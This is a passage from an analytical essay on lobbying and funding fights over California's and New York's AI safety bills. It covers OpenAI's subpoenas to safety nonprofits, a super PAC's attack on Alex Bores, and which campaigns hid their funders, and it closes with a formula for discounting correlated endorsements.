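Kwon's main reason was Encode's amicus brief. He found it suspicious that a safety organisation had sided with Musk, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". In a second post he extended the suspicion to groups that had not joined the lawsuit, writing that several organisations had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project".

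AI safety groups had their own reason to side with Musk in defending OpenAI's old structure, since a nonprofit board that controls a company can in principle put safety ahead of profit. Kwon's evidence against the Midas Project was weak too. Johnston replied that he had started the group 19 months earlier. That was around the time of Musk's first lawsuit, in early 2024, so the date alone doesn't refute Kwon. But Johnston also told Field that if Musk were the backer, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it", and the group's tax filing for the previous year showed income of less than $75,000.

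Kwon said the broad requests were normal, because lawyers ask for "all" documents on a subject and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. Ray Seilie, a litigator quoted in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, pointed out that OpenAI could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a day. He thought its choice to ask only for documents suggested that it was sincerely looking for links to Musk.

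James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such broad requests might be appropriate between two large companies but were oppressive for small nonprofits, which would have to pay for long searches or fight the requests in court. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover their legal fees. His objection applies even if OpenAI sincerely suspected Musk, because the company could still have demanded far more information than it needed to check.

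Kwon also said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. That is hard to accept, since Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, wrote that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill because they preferred uniform federal rules. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, described a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom's office to treat companies as already complying if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI.

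Kwon wrote in the same post that OpenAI had signed the European code, so it would have met that condition. OpenAI would still have had duties under the code, but Wiener's office noted that companies send their European disclosures privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 makes them publish. The exemption would have defeated much of the bill's purpose. A narrower version survived in the final text, which lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet certain conditions.

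### How the nonprofits and OpenAI's own staff replied

Calvin said of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode had three full-time employees, and its founder, Sneha Revanur, was still in college. Encode formally objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing. Lawyers working for free saved it thousands of dollars, or perhaps tens of thousands.

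Before OpenAI sent them subpoenas, two of the other groups had told it that they had no ties to Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had done so at a meeting with the company months earlier. Ekō had told it that small online donations made up more than 70 per cent of its income and that it had campaigned against Musk several times in the past year. OpenAI could have checked the claim about the campaigns, which were public. Ekō had called for Musk to lose his post in the Trump administration and put up a billboard in Times Square that showed him wearing a crown.

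Brendan Steinhauser, who ran an AI safety group that OpenAI had not subpoenaed, told Zeff that much of the movement was also very critical of Musk's company xAI. Johnston's group had said that xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Nobody has offered evidence that Musk paid for attacks on his own company as a disguise, though in theory he could have.

The subpoenas harmed even groups that refused to comply. Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He speculated that OpenAI might have wanted this. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported similar complaints of intimidation from the subpoenaed groups.

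Some of the strongest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him over what was already public. He said there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53, and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety research but accused its policy staff of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics". Steven Adler, another former employee, suspected that hardly anyone at OpenAI had known about the subpoenas.

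Achiam's criticism carries particular weight because he still worked at OpenAI and shared its opinion of Musk. He had nothing obvious to gain from siding with Encode. But he objected to how OpenAI treated its critics, and he offered no evidence about who funded them.

### What the courts decided and what emerged later

The magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence had at first let OpenAI ask about Musk's attempt to buy it. In August 2025 the court reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening" (quoted by Field). *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that at the end of that month the judge blocked further requests about the bid and any role Meta or Zuckerberg had in it, ruling that these had to wait.

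That was a setback for OpenAI, but not a ruling that its subpoena to Encode was improper. Calvin said OpenAI never answered Encode's objection. Kwon said lawyers for both sides had talked civilly, and that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the documents and refused to discuss others. By October the period for gathering evidence had closed. Kwon said most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered, but he seemed ready to pursue the matter no further.

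Evidence of covert work by Musk's associates did appear in April 2026. The New Yorker reported that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated dozens of pages of hostile research on Altman, according to Gizmodo's *In letter, OpenAI reportedly says Elon Musk and Meta are coordinating attacks*. OpenAI cited the article in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, accused Musk and Zuckerberg of a coordinated effort to undermine the company. California's attorney general said his office was reviewing the letter, ArcaMax reported.

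This makes OpenAI's general suspicion of Musk look more reasonable than it did in 2025. But paying somebody to investigate Altman is different from paying Encode to support SB 53, and the reports do not connect the two. OpenAI now has a web page setting out its case against Musk, where it mentions a smear campaign and coordination with Zuckerberg but none of the nonprofits it subpoenaed. If it had found that Musk funded one of them, this would have been an obvious place to say so.

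The trial did not settle the question either. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

Musk is indirectly linked to Encode through FLI. He was one of FLI's main donors in its early years, and FLI later supported Encode, which may be why OpenAI's lawyers named FLI in two of their requests. But an old donation to FLI, far smaller than Vitalik Buterin's later gift, is no evidence that Musk chose years later to support SB 53.

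The connection with Anthropic is more substantial on O'Leary's broader question, about backers with shares in a competitor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's money, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. One of Encode's wealthiest known supporters had therefore invested in Anthropic, an OpenAI rival that endorsed SB 53. Legislators might reasonably want to know that, but Tallinn was funding work on AI risk well before Anthropic existed, so his investment is a poor explanation for his giving.

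### How Bores wrote the RAISE Act

Bores began work on the RAISE Act before SB 1047 had failed. He told Tech Brew that he wrote a first draft in August 2024 and sent it to "all of the major developers" for comment. He wrote a second draft in December and asked for another round of corrections, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill* (2025). The bill appeared in March 2025, and legislators amended it in May and June before passing it.

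If Bores's account is right, the companies saw the bill about seven months before the public did, which does not suggest that activists wrote it in secret. But the account is his own, given in an interview after the super PAC had attacked him. He also gave no example of a clause that a developer had changed, so the companies may have commented on the draft without influencing it.

Outside influence is harder to trace in New York than in California because the RAISE Act's official sponsors, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, were legislators, so the list of sponsors doesn't show which advocacy groups offered wording.

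Governor Hochul had most of the RAISE Act replaced with the wording of California's SB 53, so much less of the final text came from Bores or anyone who had helped him. Bores and his colleagues lost the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Encode had helped draft SB 53, so Hochul's decision carried some of the group's work into a second state. A sponsor's influence can spread this way without further lobbying. Hochul presumably chose California's wording because companies were already preparing to follow it, and OpenAI and others had complained about having to meet different rules in different states.

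### Leading the Future's campaign

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (Bellan, 2025) reported that its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Common Dreams also named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. When it started, the PAC described its opponents as a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI and create a patchwork of regulation. It didn't identify any donor or group in this "vast force", so nobody could check the claim. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan spoke in similar terms of an "industrial complex" that autumn.

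On 17 November 2025 the PAC chose as its first target Bores, who was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The heads of the PAC accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). This was an attack on his motives and the effects of the bill, not a claim that anyone had faked public support for it.

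The accusation of ideology is hard to test because it could be made against anyone who wants more AI regulation or less. The claim about America's lead is easier to judge because California had already enacted similar rules for the same companies by the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act. That limits how much extra harm New York's law could do.

Common Dreams reported that Bores, who had worked in technology before entering politics, replied that if the PAC's backers feared regulation by people who understood their industry, they were "telling on themselves". It was a good campaign line, but Bores was judging a bill by who was paying to fight it, and much of the case against the bills' supporters relied on the same kind of reasoning.

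His allies also exaggerated what the bill would do. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said the bill would protect people from dangerous chatbots that were "already claiming young people's lives". The bill that legislators had passed addressed far larger disasters and was not designed to prevent the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The group may have mentioned such deaths because they were much more familiar to voters than a biological weapon.

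### Who supported Bores, and why he lost

Some effective altruists openly sought support for Bores. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the movement's main online forum, praised him for spending political capital on AI safety before it was popular. According to the post, the PAC raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone and wanted to show other politicians that anyone who opposed the big AI companies was doomed.

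An appeal like this shows that people in the movement wanted Bores to win, but not how much they gave or what share of his money came from them. Federal candidates have to report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, so large individual donors could not easily have hidden. Each could also give him no more than $3,500 per election, while a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts.

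Donations to Bores's congressional campaign can't explain why he wrote the RAISE Act, because the legislature passed it before Nadler announced his retirement. They may have rewarded him for it, and other politicians might take up AI safety in the hope of similar help, just as the attack on Bores might deter others. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported that two opposing networks of super PACs planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who agreed with them. By 2026, politicians on both sides of the issue could therefore expect well-funded support and opposition.

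Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was not a simple victory for the PAC's money. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved, and its opposition helped make him nationally known.

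Other things may also have raised his standing, since little-known candidates often gain support once a campaign gets going. The PAC's advertising may still have caused his defeat if the race was close enough. But the winner, Lasher, also supported the RAISE Act.

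## Which campaigns, on either side, hid who was paying for them?

OpenAI paid for a child safety coalition without telling some of the groups it recruited. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, advertised for supporters and then called them a grassroots movement. Among the advocates of regulation, Humans First may have hidden its organisers, and Public First Action has not named the donors behind at least $5.5 million of election money. Leading the Future does name its donors, so voters in Alex Bores's district could find out who was paying to attack him.

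Most of these campaigns took place in 2026, after legislators had voted on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so they can't explain how those bills passed. They do help show whether either side uses the methods that critics of the bills complained about. A campaign is astroturfing only if it hides who is paying for it and claims to be a movement of ordinary citizens. The questions for each campaign are therefore who paid for it, whether the people it approached knew that, and whether it claimed to be such a movement.

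### The 2024 campaign against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the public fight against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-up founders. Transformer is a newsletter whose writers favour regulating AI, though it has also criticised the funding of groups that agree with it.

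The two firms did not hide their part in this. Scott Wiener addressed both by name when he complained on 1 July about their "letters, podcasts, social media posts, a website". Campaigns of every kind use form letters, and the senders are real. The letters can still make opposition look more spontaneous than it is, since a legislator may receive the same text from many people who would not otherwise have written.

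The firms' claim to speak for "the little guy" was more doubtful. Transformer pointed out that both owned stakes in OpenAI, and that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade association that was, though it cautioned that a company may disagree with its trade association. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that Andreessen Horowitz also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Small start-ups could not have afforded a lobbyist that close to the governor, though some of them probably shared the firm's opinion of the bill.

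The campaign's worst fault was inaccuracy. The founders' letter said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This referred to the perjury clause, which was then still in the bill. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify.

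Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), accepting that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, which undercut most of the founders' claim. The firm then raised a more reasonable objection to the clause. Executives would have to swear to an account of the disasters their model might cause and the chance that their precautions would fail. Nobody can estimate these things precisely, and an executive might fear prosecution for leaving out some remote possibility. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to list every risk they could think of, making the certificates less informative.

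The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill applied to start-ups. Wiener wrote that it did not, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million. This was a poor argument, since a company spends the money it raises on much besides training a single model.

Andreessen Horowitz's objection about fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model with further training, was better founded. The bill covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune one of the largest models, and the firm noted that this rule had no minimum cost. Wiener had therefore overstated the exemption when he said that start-ups were exempt, although few could have afforded so much computing. The final text added a minimum of $10 million. The firm also warned that three existing models already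 exceeded the threshold, but their developers had trained them from scratch, so the fine-tuning rule would not have applied.

Other claims were wrong. Lovely quotes Andreessen Horowitz as saying that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazardous purposes listed in the bill. The bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. After Wiener amended the bill's shutdown rule to exclude copies outside the developer's control, the firm kept warning that the rule would kill open-source AI.

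Lovely calls the campaign dishonest, and it is hard to defend on these points. But it misled nobody about who was speaking. Andreessen Horowitz stated in its reply that it managed funds with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so Wiener could judge its financial interest for himself.

### What California's lobbying reports omit

California's disclosure database does not show how much each side spent on lobbying over SB 1047. Organisations that employ lobbyists report their total spending each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to break the total down by bill. The California Chamber of Commerce lobbies on a great many bills every session, so attributing its whole budget to SB 1047 would greatly exaggerate the opposition's spending. The same problem arises with Economic Security California Action on the sponsors' side. The total is a good measure of spending on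 SB 1047 only for a group that lobbied on no other bill.

The reports also omit much of the information needed to judge a charge of astroturfing. A trade association's report does not show which members' dues paid for the work, and a nonprofit's report does not list its donors. An article or podcast that attacks a bill without asking anyone to contact a legislator generally does not have to be reported. Any claim that one side outspent the other on SB 1047 by an exact ratio therefore relies on guesses about how organisations divided their budgets.

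### OpenAI's child safety coalition

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition grew out of a dispute between OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had supported SB 53. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a bill on children and AI that Common Sense co-sponsored, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two sides then proposed separate ballot measures, which they merged into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to identify young users and protect them from emotional manipulation and targeted advertising. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the agreement on 9 January and named OpenAI in the headline.

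OpenAI was far less open about the coalition that promoted the measure. The San Francisco Standard investigated the coalition, and several outlets summarised the findings. Three of OpenAI's lawyers had formed the coalition's political committee on 8 January, and the company had pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to the blog of Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. Emails to child safety groups in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on a flyer. When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its home page nor its list of members mentioned OpenAI, its only funder.

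Some groups learned of OpenAI's role only after joining the coalition, and at least two withdrew, Futurism reported. One organiser told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading" but would not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join because he did not want the company to write its own rules for how it treats children.

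The groups had good reason to ask who was behind the invitation, because the measure could have protected OpenAI from lawsuits. That March, the privacy organisation EPIC and other advocates asked the company to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations among teenagers.

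OpenAI could say in its defence that its support for the measure was public, and EPIC clearly knew about it. But supporting a measure is different from creating and paying for a coalition that appears to consist of independent advocates. Even some journalists missed the connection. In a story summarised in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with a group called" the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. Viewers could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was joining a coalition that already existed.

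The published accounts all rest on the Standard's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. But two groups left after learning about the funding, which suggests their surprise was real. OpenAI did not answer when Gizmodo asked about the company's role for the article *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

OpenAI's coalition omitted from its website the kind of funding information that OpenAI had demanded from Encode a few months earlier. The company later acted more openly when it asked Newsom, in a letter of 28 August titled *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), to sign a bill from three legislators on children's use of companion chatbots.

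### Build American AI's list of supporters

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for the light federal rules favoured by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. It has advertised that more than 500,000 people have joined it as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that, by the beginning of March 2026, the group had paid Google and Meta $500,000 to $600,000 for the advertisements that collected these names. The advertisements had received 10 million to 12 million views. If nearly all the first 500,000 supporters came from the advertisements, each supporter cost the group $1.00 to $1.20.

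Many of the people on the list are probably real, but it is hard to know what they thought they were supporting. The group asked them in advertisements to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. One advertisement included the line "Congress must act now", which could appeal to someone who wanted strict regulation. Yet the group uses a template letter to ask legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations", and Transformer found no proposal from the group for what a national standard should contain.

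Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware", software that a company announces but never delivers. But Carson is a rival, and even a list of lukewarm supporters can be useful. Transformer compares Build American AI with Stand With Crypto, a group created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto formed local chapters, graded politicians on their positions and brought advocates to the Capitol. Few of its members became serious organisers, but they let the industry talk about the "crypto voter" instead of a few executives. OpenAI's Chris Lehane often gets credit for that strategy.

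By the end of 2025, Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000, almost enough to pay for the advertisements. The payment is listed in public federal election records. Build American AI has not named any other donors, and neither group addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign. Build American AI claimed to represent ordinary citizens and hid some of its donors, but it did not hide its connection to Leading the Future.

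Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, had already spoken for one project whose legal form was difficult for outsiders to discover. He ran the Digital First Project, which turned out to be part of a nonprofit called American Resolve and not a separate organisation. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examined American Resolve, which was set up by a vice-president of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm where Leamer had worked. In 2022 and 2023, American Resolve sent more than three-quarters of its spending to the firm. This does not show that Build American AI works the same way.

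### Paid influencers on both sides

Build American AI also paid people to promote its message on social media, according to a WIRED report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation, and marketing agencies then offered $5,000 for TikTok videos presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. One suggested script, written as if it were a mother's own thoughts, had the speaker say she had "just learned" that China was trying to overtake the United States and worry about her children's personal data.

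One Instagram post from an influencer with 1.4 million followers was initially labeled as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it, so viewers could not judge the sponsor's interest. The post now names Build American AI as a partner, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of WIRED's findings. OpenAI and Palantir both denied having funded the group. Neither denial rules out gifts from the companies' executives, several of whom support Leading the Future.

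In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* revealed a larger operation, identifying more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles, mostly without saying so. Many of the articles defended sales of advanced chips to China or attacked "AI doomers". The influencers' links passed through a tracking address that Model Republic connects to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays by the click or sign-up. Urban Legend declined to comment.

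This is good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but it does not identify most of the clients. Only one post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, so the nonprofit may have had nothing to do with the others. Three of the articles took a cautious view of AI, and someone who favoured regulation may have paid for those. Model Republic also has a side in the dispute, because it belongs to the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. But it has published its data, so others can check the links.

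AI safety groups hire influencers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, paid for videos by popular YouTube creators. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow, a science programme hosted by Hank Green, received 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total.

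The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60 per cent of their work in that time to concern AI's effects on society. Some fellows cover jobs instead of extinction, but the requirement still gives the fellowship influence over what their followers hear about, even if it does not dictate the fellows' opinions.

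ControlAI's chief executive discussed the payments with the newspaper, and Green confirmed that his post was paid for. Green also said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, which a sponsor trying to fake conviction would not have wanted him to say. The article does not describe how each video disclosed the payment to viewers, which matters more to them than what the sponsor later told a reporter. On the available evidence, ControlAI bought publicity fairly openly and did not present the creators as a spontaneous movement.

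### Humans First and the Center for AI Safety

Humans First calls itself a "nonpartisan social movement" that puts AI's future "in the hands of everyday people". In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel claimed in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in his newsletter The Dossier, that effective altruists had built the group to win over conservatives. He reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated it in California without advertising where they worked, and that they incorporated a companion lobbying organisation two months later. He added that most of the people on the group's early Instagram account worked for organisations aligned with effective altruism.

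If this is right, it is a serious problem for Humans First. A group that speaks for "everyday people" should say that professional AI safety advocates founded it, especially when it asks for the trust of conservatives who may dislike those advocates. But Schachtel's article quotes neither the incorporation papers nor a reply from the group, so this account of its founding is still his claim.

His evidence about money is weaker still. He cites more than $12 million that CAIS received from Coefficient Giving, which shows who funded the founders' employer, but he does not identify a payment from either organization to Humans First. Two employees could have started the group in their spare time, or CAIS could have planned and financed it. A record of who paid for the website, the staff and the town hall meetings would help show which happened.

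Schachtel also wrote that the group's real aim was to censor what AI systems may say, but he quoted no Humans First proposal to do so. He was more careful about its best-known conservative supporters, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, accepting that they probably held their views already. Both had signed a declaration on AI that the Future of Life Institute helped bring about. He wrote that the organisers "harvested" those views and did not create them, which would also be true of most successful coalitions.

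In April The Dossier declared itself vindicated. Humans First had appointed Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, as its chair, and announced that it would work only with conservatives. Its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. Schachtel argued that the members of a real movement would have revolted against such a sudden change. The change does suggest that staff ran Humans First and that its members had little say. But the group announced the split in a press release, and it did not hide that it had two wings. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy as "Head of Left Coalition" at Humans First.

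By October, Humans First had published an "America First AI Policy" that included visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). That proposal is unexpected from a group that, according to Schachtel, exists to covertly promote a progressive agenda. It suggests that the conservatives who now lead the group have some influence over what it says.

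Model Republic identifies Schachtel as senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, and found that Urban Legend's influencers shared his articles. Two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are executives at Craft Ventures, David Sacks's investment firm, according to Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*. An episode list in Schachtel (2026), in *Archive*, shows that he interviewed Leamer of Build American AI in July, ten days after an episode on "astroturf operations". None of this refutes what he wrote about Humans First, but his readers deserved to know about any such position he held at the time, just as supporters of Humans First deserved to know who had founded it.

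CAIS has since backed a popular campaign openly. In October 2026, a group called Team Human recruited online creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them to ask for a global slowdown in AI development. CAIS said in a press release that it supported the campaign and would deliver the signatures to legislators. The campaign recruits the public much as Build American AI does, but anyone who reads the announcement can see who is helping to run it.

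### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, passes money to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. The super PACs must report the nonprofit as the source, but voters do not learn who gave the nonprofit the money. In April 2026, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way from donors Public First Action would not name.

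The calculation depends on a condition of Anthropic's $20 million gift, the only publicly known donation to Public First Action. The group may not use Anthropic's money to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million for the super PACs must have come from someone else. Anthropic's gift could still help indirectly, because if it covers the group's staff and other costs, Public First Action can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

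Six people gave directly to the super PACs, which had to name them. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. He said routing some donations through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but Public First Action's silence about its own donors is awkward because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue.

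Leading the Future is more open about its funding because it reports its donors directly, although Build American AI, which it helps to fund, can keep its other donors secret. Federal law bars the AI company Perplexity from election spending because it is a government contractor, but it found a way to contribute to Leading the Future through a legally separate company, Perplex AI, which gave $100,000.

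Public First Action has hidden its donors, but it has not pretended to be a spontaneous movement. It describes itself as raising up "the American public's call for AI safeguards", which is ordinary political language and much less specific than a claim to have half a million grassroots members. It also describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", which is awkward for a group that received $20 million from one of the world's most valuable AI companies. Even so, voters know that it is a political committee.

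The hidden donors matter to the state bills because Wiener ran for Congress in 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him. Like the donations to Bores, the money came too late to explain the bills, but voters might still want to know who provided it.

Even when a donor is named, the donor's purpose can be hard to see. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the midterm elections. An ad in Utah praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while one in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". A voter could not tell from either slogan that the money came from people with an interest in AI policy.

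The table applies the same three questions to each campaign. "Partly" in the third column means that some of the people a campaign approached could have found out who was behind it, or that the campaign disclosed only some of its backers.

| Campaign | Who paid | Did the people it approached know? | Did it claim to be a movement of ordinary citizens? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator against SB 1047 | The two firms | Yes | No, though they claimed to speak for small start-ups | Open lobbying with several false claims |
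| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | Some groups did not | It looked like a coalition of independent advocates | A front group, and the clearest case of hidden funding |
| Build American AI's list of supporters | Leading the Future and unnamed donors | Partly | Yes | Close to astroturfing |
| Build American AI's influencers | Build American AI | Partly; at least one label left out the payer | The suggested script imitated an ordinary parent | Astroturfing where viewers could not see who had paid |
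| ControlAI's videos | ControlAI | Partly; it confirmed the payments to a newspaper | No | Paid publicity |
| Humans First | Unknown | Not at first, according to The Dossier | Yes | Possible astroturfing, unproven without records of its funding |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, and unnamed donors for the election money | Partly | No | Hidden donors, but not astroturfing |

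## Does it count against a bill that its supporters share donors or a belief?

Shared donors are a good reason to give less weight to the number of groups that endorse a bill, but they don't show that the bill is bad. A shared belief doesn't show that either, unless the people who hold it have stopped listening to objections, which is roughly what critics meant when they called supporters of the AI bills a cult. AI safety groups did form a close social circle with few funders. But they argued openly about the bills, the AI companies and the size of the danger, and some prominent scientists outside the circle came to share their concern.

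### The case for discounting endorsements

Few state legislators can judge whether a future AI model could help someone make a pathogen, so they rely on people who seem to know. A long list of supporters suggests that many people examined the question separately and reached the same answer, but it is much weaker evidence of that if most of them depend on the same donors or learned about the subject from the same few writers.

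Ball made this argument in August 2024. He wrote that after ChatGPT appeared, "doomers" led almost all the groups working on AI policy, and that most of these people and their money came from effective altruism. The groups had official-sounding names, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, so an outsider might not have noticed what they had in common. Legislators, "not knowing any better", turned to them because nobody else had shown up. On this account, legislators mistook one opinion for several, which didn't require anyone to lie or take a bribe.

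Ball exaggerated how empty the field was, since business lobbyists were already working on AI in Washington in 2022, but his general point doesn't depend on that. The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that the weight of experts' agreement depends on whether we should have expected it before hearing from them. If it was certain in advance that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion counts only as much as one of their opinions would alone.

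### How much are twenty endorsements worth?

Most cases fall between complete independence and certain agreement. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a paper on how judges' opinions depend on one another, presents a formula for these cases, which Clemen and Winkler published in 1985. The formula gives how many independent experts would be as informative as a larger group whose errors are related.

Treat each endorsement as an estimate of how good a bill is, with some error. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two endorsers. At r = 0 their mistakes are unrelated, and at r = 1 they always make the same mistake. If each error has variance s², the average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m, while the average of n correlated estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal gives:

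m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table applies the formula to three lists of endorsements. The values of r are illustrative, since nobody has measured r for any of the AI bills.

| Endorsements (n) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation of r = 0.1 reduces twenty endorsements to the equivalent of about seven independent ones. At r = 0.5, twenty are equivalent to about two, and collecting another eighty adds almost nothing, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r.

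Supporters from outside the circle add far more. Suppose that 15 of the 20 endorsers make errors with a correlation of 0.5, and that the other five err independently of them and of one another. The 15 are then worth 1.9 independent endorsements and the five are worth five, for a total of 6.9. Support from unions, universities and campaign groups that mainly work on other issues grew from four organisations for SB 1047 to 17 for SB 53. By this reasoning, that growth matters more than the growth of the whole list from 39 to 54.

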